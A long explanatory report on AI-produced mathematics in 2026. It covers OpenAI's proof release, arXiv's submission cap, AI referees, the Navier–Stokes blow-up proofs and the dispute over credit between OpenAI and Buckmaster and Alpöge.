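Other people worked on the prose. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited everyone from students to professors to improve the write-ups, which they described as hard to understand and sometimes short of citations. They also asked for volunteers in each field to review the changes. Terence Tao, who published the invitation on his blog, used Claude to revise one of the manuscripts. Revising with AI is a fast way to make a text more readable, but someone has to check the new version too, because a smoother explanation can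 hide a gap. In November the committee behind MathHelm (2026) announced a forum where mathematicians can discuss AI-generated papers.

Readers might find the main idea of a proof sooner if they could see how the model arrived at it. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had written each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. He also wrote that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, which was too harsh, since OpenAI did publish the number of problems attempted. OpenAI has promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases and to fund workshops and conferences on major results by AI.

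### The load on arXiv

Mathematicians usually post preprints on a server called arXiv, but OpenAI's October manuscripts were not there. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, so one person would have needed 30 years to post all 722.

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), the server's managers called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions in all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Moderators screen papers but don't referee them, so the extra papers also make more work for journals and readers.

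Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026). That is about 4% more than in September. The cap may have limited the rise, but it only stops people who would otherwise submit at least three papers in a month, and coauthors can take turns submitting.

It is hard to say how much of the growth comes from AI. According to Cosme Llópez, the share of mathematics submissions that disclosed a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% by 20 August. The true share is probably higher, since some authors won't have disclosed AI's contribution.

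### Can AI reviewers do the reading?

AI systems can read 722 manuscripts far faster than people can, so they are a natural choice as referees. Liu describes OSVerify, a refereeing system in which one agent flags possible errors and another checks whether they are real. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a number theory paper in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found an error in it and suggested fixes, though it ran on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

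In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify also found mistakes that the company's own model had overlooked. This is good evidence that AI reviewers can catch errors that other models miss. But these examples don't show how many errors OSVerify itself misses, and they were selected by Liu, who presents it as one of his group's systems.

A reviewer can accept a bad proof or reject a good one, and the available measurements of both errors are rough. ProofCouncil's critics made both errors in First Proof's June round. Experts agreed with QED's verifier on every proof it accepted, but there were only 17.

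An AI reviewer's detection rate and false-alarm rate both matter for a large release. Suppose that 5% of 700 papers contain a serious error, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the bad papers but also flags 10% of the good ones. It would catch about 32 of the 35 bad papers and flag about 67 good ones, so roughly two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms. Specialists would still benefit from starting with about 100 flagged papers instead of all 700, but they couldn't be certain that the other 600 were sound, since three or four would contain serious errors.

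AI reviewers are already useful for deciding what people should read first. But their approval is a much weaker reason to accept a proof than a Lean check, provided the statement checked in Lean matches the intended theorem.

### Is a correct proof that nobody understands finished?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The computer went through too many cases for a person to follow, and mathematicians long debated whether this was a proof at all. Liu points out that people had at least devised the strategy, which reduced the problem to a finite number of cases. With an AI's proof, people may not understand the strategy either.

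The best argument that such a proof is finished is that people can use a theorem without reading its proof. Mathematicians routinely do this with long proofs by other people, and they publish many results of the form "if this hypothesis is true, then so is that". OpenAI's October theorem, which has a Lean proof, states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the theorem makes many such results unconditional. It also implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). These consequences hold whether or not anyone has followed the argument. The same is true of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof Alpöge released without a readable version.

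Huiberts would reply that an author's job includes more than getting the theorem right. A journal would send back a poorly explained paper, and the paper's ideas wouldn't enter the shared body of mathematics until someone fixed the exposition. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this job by failing to credit ideas properly and by splitting 372 results into 719 files.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) adds a practical argument for understanding. If mathematicians understood the ideas behind all 372 results, they could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. This argument is particularly strong for the unit distance problem because few people need to know how many pairs of points can be one unit apart. Most of the value of the disproof therefore lies in its method, which a computer doesn't explain when it reports only that the proof is correct.

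The Association for Human Mathematics goes further in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), objecting that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds this absurd and compares it to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. The comparison supports both sides, because Ramanujan's formulas were worth having before anyone understood them, but he gave few proofs, and other mathematicians spent decades working out why they were true and what followed from them.

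Aaronson allows that people could also leave it to AI models to understand and apply ideas. This may have already started, since four other papers in the October release cite the 7/8 result. If models can keep building on each other's proofs, progress in proving theorems may not require human understanding, and people would have to defend that understanding as something they value for its own sake.

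Neither argument helps when a manuscript has no Lean proof and nobody has read it carefully. Other mathematicians can't safely cite its theorem or reuse its method. After the withdrawals, 419 of OpenAI's manuscripts still had no Lean proof of their main result, and readers had only the company's word that these manuscripts were correct.

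## How was the Navier–Stokes problem solved?

A month before that release, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a more famous result, which did have a Lean proof. It said its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The agents had constructed a flow whose speed grows without bound in finite time, or "blows up", while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Ten weeks later, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, also working with AI, proved that a flow can blow up with no outside force.

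### The equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. If the density is constant, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity and p is the pressure, and both vary from point to point and over time. The terms have the following meanings:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
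- (u · ∇)u is the change a parcel of fluid undergoes because it moves to a place where the flow is different. Water entering a narrow stretch of pipe speeds up in this way, even if the flow at each point is steady.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- νΔu is friction within the fluid, which slows parcels that move faster than their neighbours and speeds up slower ones. The number ν is the viscosity, which is higher for honey than for water.
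- f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out of it, so the fluid can't be compressed.

Setting ν to 0 gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Friction works against a blow-up by evening out differences in speed, but it doesn't become stronger relative to (u · ∇)u at small scales. If a swirl shrinks to half its width and doubles its speed, both terms become eight times as large. The smaller swirl also has only half as much energy, because its speed squared is four times as large and its volume is an eighth of what it was. A limited supply of energy therefore doesn't rule out ever smaller and faster swirls.

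In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist for all time if one allows them to be rough in places. The open question was whether they stay smooth, meaning that one can differentiate them any number of times.

### The four versions

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem in 2000. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

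| Version | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What one has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A periodic box | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever with bounded energy |
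| D | A periodic box | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever |

In a periodic box, fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. When the fluid fills all of space, the starting flow and the force must also die away quickly at large distances.

C and D allow the smooth force to be zero, so a blow-up without a force would prove C or D and refute A or B. A blow-up that needs a force proves C or D but leaves A and B open.

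### A cascade of layers

In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a blow-up of the Euler equations in a cylinder, and similar techniques came to dominate the field. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead used methods that don't rely on computers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, this made them oddballs in the area.

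They build a flow from infinitely many layers, each of them harmless, whose sum blows up. Simple waves show how that can happen. Suppose layer n has the velocity

2⁻ⁿ sin(4ⁿx)

and appears at time 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The layers' greatest speeds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the total speed stays bounded. But the slope of layer n at x = 0 is 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 2ⁿ, so the slopes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Before time 1 only finitely many layers are present and the total is smooth. At time 1 the slope becomes infinite. These waves don't solve a fluid equation, but some of the real constructions blow up in the same way, with a bounded speed and an unbounded velocity gradient.

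If the outside force created each layer at full strength, the force would have to blow up too. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead use the force to create a very weak layer, which the existing flow then amplifies. Tao (2026) explains that the new layer grows exponentially and has hardly any effect on the older ones until it dominates just before the blow-up.

*Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) describes how this works for the Boussinesq equations, which model a fluid whose density varies slightly. The flow in one layer squeezes stripes of heavier and lighter fluid closer together. The sharper differences in density make the fluid rotate faster, and that rotation squeezes the stripes in the next layer.

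The calculation is easier to follow in a general form. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026), Tao writes the fluid equation as N(u) = f, where N stands for everything the equation does to the velocity. Suppose one already has a flow u₁ with force f₁, so N(u₁) = f₁. Adding a much finer layer u₂ changes the required force by

N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁).

This difference has to be tiny even though u₂ is fairly large. It contains the effect of the new layer on itself and the effects of the old and new layers on each other. Laín-Sanclemente explains how to deal with both. One chooses a wave that would be almost a steady flow on its own, so its effect on itself is negligible. The new layer is also so small that the older flow is almost linear across it, so a few ordinary differential equations are enough to track the layer's position, shape and strength.

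So the original problem becomes an infinite list of much simpler equations, which can be solved one after another. The small errors from all the approximations go into the outside force.

### Why the force was too rough

Those errors also form an infinite sum, and this caused the trouble. Suppose the error from layer n is 8⁻ⁿ sin(4ⁿx). Differentiating it multiplies its size by 4ⁿ, which gives:

| | Size for layer n | Sum over all layers |
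|---|---|---|
| Force | 8⁻ⁿ | Finite |
| First derivative | 2⁻ⁿ | Finite |
| Second derivative | 2ⁿ | Infinite |

Each layer's force is perfectly smooth, but the total has no second derivative. The actual force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023) was about as smooth as this total. *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations* (2024), which they wrote with Fan Zheng, proves blow-up for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened friction. That force also had limited smoothness, whereas versions C and D require derivatives of every order.

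The errors therefore have to shrink much faster. If the error from layer n had size 4^(−n²), its k-th derivative would have size 4^(kn − n²). For any fixed k, n² eventually outgrows kn, so the k-th derivatives of the errors have a finite sum over all layers.

According to Laín-Sanclemente, one way to make the force smooth is to add smaller sublayers that cancel the roughest part of the error. Further sublayers can then reduce the smaller error that remains. If the number of sublayers grows without limit as the blow-up approaches, the total force can be smooth.

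### Buckmaster and Alpöge's smooth force

Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to extend this method with AI. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the newer GPT-6 Astra only to audit arguments and write them up.

Progress was slow for most of a year. The pair worked through the literature, improved several preliminary results, and eventually obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. On 15 August 2026 they obtained blow-ups with a smooth force for the Boussinesq equations and the three-dimensional Euler equations. They verified the proof in Lean on 22 August.

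The proof was correct but barely readable. Buckmaster told Quanta Magazine that the first version Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". According to Scientific American, the two then went through the proof step by step, trying to make it understandable to other researchers.

They released three papers late on 7 September, earlier than planned, because word of their work had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for their quality and wrote that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". Tao thought the introduction to the Boussinesq paper was in pretty good shape, but he learned the main ideas from Buckmaster in a half-hour phone call.

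Tao also thought their variant of the method was highly likely to extend to the Navier–Stokes equations. The pair believed they had already found a blow-up for the version of the equations with weakened friction, but they held that paper back because its Lean verification was unfinished.

### OpenAI's search

OpenAI had started its own search on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff set a new internal model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents received versions A and B of the problem, and others received C and D. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

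The agents first succeeded on the Euler equations, which OpenAI had included as an easier problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blow-up without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the search.

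The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many tokens as Claude used in its August search on the zeta function and more than 20 times as many as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took.

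### What the tokens cost

The internal model had no public price, but the cost can be roughly estimated from the prices of other models. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025, and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. At those prices, 130 billion tokens would cost between $1.3 million and $3.25 million.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. This is compatible with the calculated figure, especially since the calculation leaves out the text that the agents read, which companies also charge for. However, a company's own costs can be lower than its prices. Across all the problems it attempted, OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens, which would cost $3 million to $7.5 million at the same prices.

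### A vortex with a smooth force

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that makes a fluid initially at rest blow up at time 1. The fluid's motion stays within a bounded region, and its energy stays bounded. This proves version C. Because the region is bounded, the same flow also fits in a periodic box, which proves version D.

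Making a fluid blow up is easy if the force doesn't have to be smooth. One can choose any flow that blows up and satisfies the second equation, substitute it into the first, and define the force as whatever is left over. The hard part is finding a flow that becomes infinitely fast while that force stays smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals towards an axis and escapes along it in both directions. The core of the vortex keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks, but it becomes more and more elongated. Write τ for the time left until the blow-up, and h for a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Up to constant factors,

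- the core's radius is τ^(1/2),
- its height is τ^(1/2 − h),
- its greatest speed is τ^(−1/2 − h).

The core's volume is proportional to its radius squared times its height, or τ^(3/2 − h). Multiplying this by the speed squared gives an energy proportional to τ^(1/2 − 3h), which goes to zero as τ does. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times as narrow and slightly more than ten times as fast, but its energy falls by a factor of nine or ten.

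The vortex also has to join a calmer flow outside it. In the ring between them, the terms of the equation don't balance, and the force needed to make up the difference would grow without bound. OpenAI's solution adds small waves, or pulses, to the ring so that the fluid itself supplies that force.

These pulses can carry momentum even though their velocity averages out to zero. Fluid that moves outward with more spin than average carries angular momentum outward, and fluid that moves inward with less spin than average has the same effect, just as −1 × −1 equals 1. OpenAI uses two families of pulses because the ring needs the right transport of momentum both around the axis and along it.

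A tiny outside force starts each pulse. The pulse then grows exponentially by taking energy from the vortex, until friction damps it. As the blow-up approaches, the pulses become ever finer in space and time. Further corrections cancel the remaining errors, and the force that is left is smooth.

### Reading the 166 pages

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), an essay from shortly after the announcement, reports that the written proof is 166 pages long and the Lean version 616,000 lines. At that point, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole proof.

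Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A mismatch wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But it would mean that the Lean check doesn't verify the 166-page written argument, which is the part people can learn from.

Specialists were already rewriting that argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) reconstructs the vortex in a more readable form and uses a new linear model to explain its core. Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original contribution. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), covers the pulses.

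### Removing the force

Most researchers wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, but OpenAI's theorem relies on a very contrived one. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (September 2026). Córdoba defended the use of a force, arguing that every fluid we know of is subject to one. That is a good reason to allow forces such as gravity, but a weaker reason to care about a force designed to cause a blow-up.

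On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's blow-up disappears without the force, so settling A and B required a new idea.

Buckmaster and Alpöge settled both on 20 November. Their 79-page paper proves that a smooth flow can blow up without an outside force, both in all of space and in a periodic box. They again relied heavily on AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the strategy as one experts had expected might work. The strategy starts with a computer calculation of a flow that approximately repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

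A similar argument proves that 2 has a square root. A calculator gives 1.414² = 1.999396, slightly too small, and 1.415² = 2.002225, slightly too large. The square changes continuously, so it must equal 2 somewhere in between, even though nobody has written down the exact number. For a fluid, the approximation is an entire flow, and the proof has to control the errors everywhere at once.

The Lean version has about 600,000 lines, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026). It assumes that a suitable numerical approximation exists, and a separate computation has to supply one. As of 21 November, the pair had published only a digital fingerprint of that approximation, so others couldn't yet repeat the computation. Tao considered the strategy broadly clear but wrote that the paper needed more work to count as a professionally written proof.

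With Matei Coiculescu, Buckmaster and Alpöge also released a more readable proof, formalized in Lean, that the Euler equations blow up without a force.

| Made public | By | Equations | Outside force | Effect on versions A to D | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Euler | Limited smoothness | None | *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* |
| 7 September 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Porous medium, Boussinesq, Euler | Smooth | None | Tao |
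| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Euler | None | None | OpenAI |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | Proves C and D | OpenAI |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None | None | Tao |
| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None | Refutes A and B; also implies C and D | Tao, Faisal |

### How similar are the September proofs?

OpenAI says its proofs and the pair's "differ significantly". It adds that even the Euler theorems are different, since only the pair's uses a force. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right about the Euler theorems.

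Specialists have mostly stressed the Navier–Stokes proof's similarities to earlier work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called OpenAI's strategy "closely related" to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. It cited three entries in OpenAI's reference list, but those entries are other works in the version of the paper on OpenAI's website. That version's survey of previous research doesn't mention the three mathematicians. Laín-Sanclemente, who works with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, lists OpenAI, Alpöge and Buckmaster among those who have used layer cascades. Of these three, only Buckmaster is also on the list of people who have used self-similar flows, which keep their shape as they shrink.

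The details of OpenAI's proof fit both categories. As in a cascade, a tiny force creates fine waves, the existing flow amplifies them, and the process repeats at ever smaller scales. But the vortex that blows up is nearly self-similar, and the pulses serve mainly to keep the force smooth by pushing back on the vortex. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, by contrast, the new layers hardly affect the old ones, and the blow-up comes from the layers themselves.

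So the proof shares a strategy with the earlier work but uses it in a substantially different construction. OpenAI's agents are therefore unlikely to have simply adapted a finished proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had no such proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations in September. We can't tell from the difference in construction where the agents got the strategy, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing for years.

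## What is disputed about the Navier–Stokes result?

Before he had seen the proof by OpenAI's agents, Tristan Buckmaster asked where they had got their strategy. Late on 7 September 2026, he published a four-page statement about his dealings with the company, along with the three papers he and Levent Alpöge had rushed out. He wrote that OpenAI had started on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about the pair's work, and that he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into its product Codex. He also wrote that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, had wanted Alpöge left off the list of authors because Alpöge works for Anthropic. But Buckmaster added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

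OpenAI replied the next day in the post that announced its proof. Bubeck and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave accounts on X. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports both in detail, and eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) includes many of the other posts. Much of the argument concerns private messages and calls, and TNW did not independently verify either side's version of them.

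### Chronology

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find blow-ups with a smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations | Asserted by Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Asserted by Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | Asserted by OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model on the open ones | Agreed that a rumour came first; the date is OpenAI's |
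| 2 September (probably) | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee unprompted | Asserted by Bubeck |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI, who asks for details and offers computing power | Asserted by Buckmaster, who quotes both emails |
| 1–5 September | OpenAI's researchers or agents see the pair's drafts | Denied by OpenAI; Buckmaster says he doesn't know |
| 5 September | The agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof | Asserted by OpenAI |
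| 6 September | Bubeck and a colleague talk to Buckmaster, without Alpöge | Agreed |
| 6 September | Bubeck asks for Alpöge's removal from authorship | Asserted by Buckmaster; Bubeck denies asking this for Alpöge's own work |
| 7 September | The pair release three papers, and Buckmaster his statement | Agreed |
| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof | Agreed |
| 9 September | OpenAI says Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts cannot have influenced its system | Asserted by OpenAI |
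| 11 September | The Clay Mathematics Institute comments on the prize | Agreed |

### The rumour

Nobody disputes that a rumour prompted OpenAI's attempt. OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI also cites the sudden improvement in its new model as a reason. It tried all six Millennium problems that were then open, and its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any," as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

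How much the rumour gave away matters more. The best-known version was a post by Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, predicting an announcement that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. It drew 3.4 million views. According to eChai Ventures, Curran named the wrong problem, wrongly credited Anthropic and wrongly said that experts were already reviewing the proof.

Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, spent a weekend trying to trace the rumour. He had first heard it third-hand from an OpenAI employee, and none of the OpenAI staff who were spreading it could name a source outside the company. Glazer later heard that in the original version, Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture *true*. For Navier–Stokes, that would presumably mean smooth flows always stay smooth, the opposite of what Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to show. A team that had heard only this version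 would have learned that the problem was within reach, but nothing useful about how to solve it.

However, OpenAI may have heard more than this. Buckmaster wrote that Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to the company. Buckmaster didn't say what the information was.

OpenAI also heard from Buckmaster himself on 3 September, while its agents were working. His email contained no mathematics, but he mentioned the rumour about a major open problem and wrote that the pair would shortly post work "in this area". Buckmaster specialises in fluids, so the recipient could have guessed which problem he meant.

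OpenAI's own figures imply that it decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes on that day or later. The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started, so the search can't have begun much before the morning of 1 September. The Euler solution, which OpenAI gives as its reason for the switch, came about 50 hours into the search, so the switch happened on 3 September at the earliest. The timing doesn't show that the email influenced anyone, and OpenAI's stated reason is sensible, but dated copies of the prompts would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

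### The drafts

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Bubeck repeated the denial at a press briefing on 8 September. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," he said, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

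Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts, and that the model ran on high-security machines without live access to the web. The agents' stored copy of the internet can't have included the pair's papers, which came out two days after the agents finished. Buckmaster offers no evidence that anyone at OpenAI read his drafts.

Outsiders can't easily check the denial. TNW points out that no monitoring system detected an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki, and says that releasing the agents' logs, among other things, could help settle the matter.

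The denial also doesn't rule out that someone at OpenAI who hadn't seen the pair's drafts had heard that they were using a smooth force. Bubeck says that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. If so, the staff are unlikely to have written detailed mathematical hints, but they wouldn't have needed expertise to pass on a tip about which version of the problem to try.

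### The Codex sessions

A company can train a model on past conversations without any employee or agent looking them up. Buckmaster therefore asked on the calls whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions and whether the model had access to them. By his account, he was told that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training.

Two days later, OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. De-identified data has had the names removed, so a de-identified draft would still contain the mathematics.

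Alpöge gave OpenAI "props" for "straight coming clean". Buckmaster responded to a different sentence, in which OpenAI said it had been training the model since 28 August. He took this as an admission that OpenAI had used data from after the pair's breakthrough, and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop that customer. But the training start date doesn't show when OpenAI collected the data, and the model may have been learning only from older text.

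On 9 September OpenAI made a much stronger statement to the New York Times, saying "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, through training or otherwise. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement.

Those two months go back to about 9 July, so they include the breakthrough of 15 August. The denial therefore covers the prompts most likely to have helped with the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations. It does not cover earlier prompts, although the pair had worked together for most of a year and had put drafts into Codex throughout. Some of their work on a smooth-force blow-up for a porous material, which they found before the August breakthrough, may date from before July. The denial also does not cover any prompts by Alpöge or any use of other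 OpenAI products. OpenAI could stand by both statements without contradiction, because its caveat of 8 September could still apply to whatever the denial of 9 September leaves out.

Showing that the prompts never entered the training data would be one way to rule out their influence. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). According to TNW, the facts that would settle the question include which products and plans the pair used and whether their data was eligible for training. No independent process had tested the competing accounts when TNW published its report.

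### The argument from similarity

Buckmaster became suspicious when OpenAI told him that its model had found a forced blow-up. He saw the word "forced" as "a bright red flag" because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen the route through a smooth force, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had opened, and he knew of almost nobody else who was working on it. He did not believe that a model given only the problem statement would find this route within a few days.

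This is weaker evidence than it would be if OpenAI had run a single search and let the agents choose a direction. By the company's account, separate groups of agents covered all four versions of the problem. The groups assigned versions C and D didn't have to think of using a smooth force, because the problem statement includes one.

The November results weaken the inference further. A and B turned out to be false, so any agents that tried to prove them were bound to fail, and whoever solved the official problem had to prove C or D. A forced blow-up is also no harder to find than an unforced one, because the force may be zero. One would therefore expect a successful large search to find a forced blow-up, whether or not anyone had leaked the pair's idea.

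OpenAI's account of the four versions doesn't rule out a leak, because it comes from the company itself and doesn't include the dates when the groups received each version. Buckmaster wrote that he learned on the calls that OpenAI had started with the unforced problem. If it added versions C and D later, its reason would matter. Staff also sent follow-up prompts to the group that found the proof. OpenAI says these prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

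Similarities in the mathematics would be better evidence than the use of a force. Altman wrote that, now that OpenAI could see the pair's work, "the approaches appear to be different." At the press briefing, according to Scientific American, Bubeck said that the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but granted that their Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's.

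The published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could explain that similarity, since Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work. People who start from the same papers can produce similar proofs without seeing each other's drafts, but a team could also have read the papers and received a tip to take them seriously. What OpenAI's proof shares with those papers is therefore not evidence for or against a leak.

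If the two teams' work shares features that aren't in the published papers, those papers can't be the source of the similarity. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed to make the force smooth, so specialists looking for influence should compare how the two teams did that. OpenAI's proof uses pulses, which work differently from the layers of a cascade, and this is some evidence of independent work on this step.

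After starting to read OpenAI's proof, Alpöge wrote that it looked closer to another Euler blow-up proof that he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had just released. This comparison is potentially more damaging, because if OpenAI's proof shares unusual features with an unpublished draft that appear in no public paper, the drafts become a much more plausible source. But Alpöge named no such features, and he was giving his first impression of a 166-page paper. To test the comparison, specialists would need dated copies of the pair's other proof and, ideally, the agents' logs.

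### What OpenAI proposed about authorship

Bubeck first approached Alpöge, by text. He wrote that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", offered to share everything, including the prompts, and promised that "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." OpenAI says it believed at the time, because of the rumour, that the pair had their own Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck later confirmed that a circulating screenshot of the message was genuine.

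Alpöge asked exactly which theorem OpenAI had proved, and did not join the calls. When Buckmaster joined, Bubeck was surprised to learn that the pair had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI proposed either that the pair post their Euler result and OpenAI post its Navier–Stokes result a day later, or that Buckmaster alone write the Navier–Stokes paper after posting the Euler result, and acknowledge in it that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He declined both.

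Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and that Bubeck complained about how annoying it was that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for Alpöge to be removed from his own work. He says he told Buckmaster that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" while they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be the lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

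In both accounts, OpenAI was willing to have Buckmaster as an author of a Navier–Stokes paper but didn't want Alpöge, because of his employer. Neither man describes a specific plan to take Alpöge's name off the Euler papers. The main disagreement is about whether Alpöge had any claim to the Navier–Stokes paper. If the agents' proof was entirely OpenAI's, the company took nothing from him by inviting only Buckmaster to rewrite it. But if the proof owed something to the route the two men had chosen together, Buckmaster would have been accepting credit for joint work while Alpöge got none.

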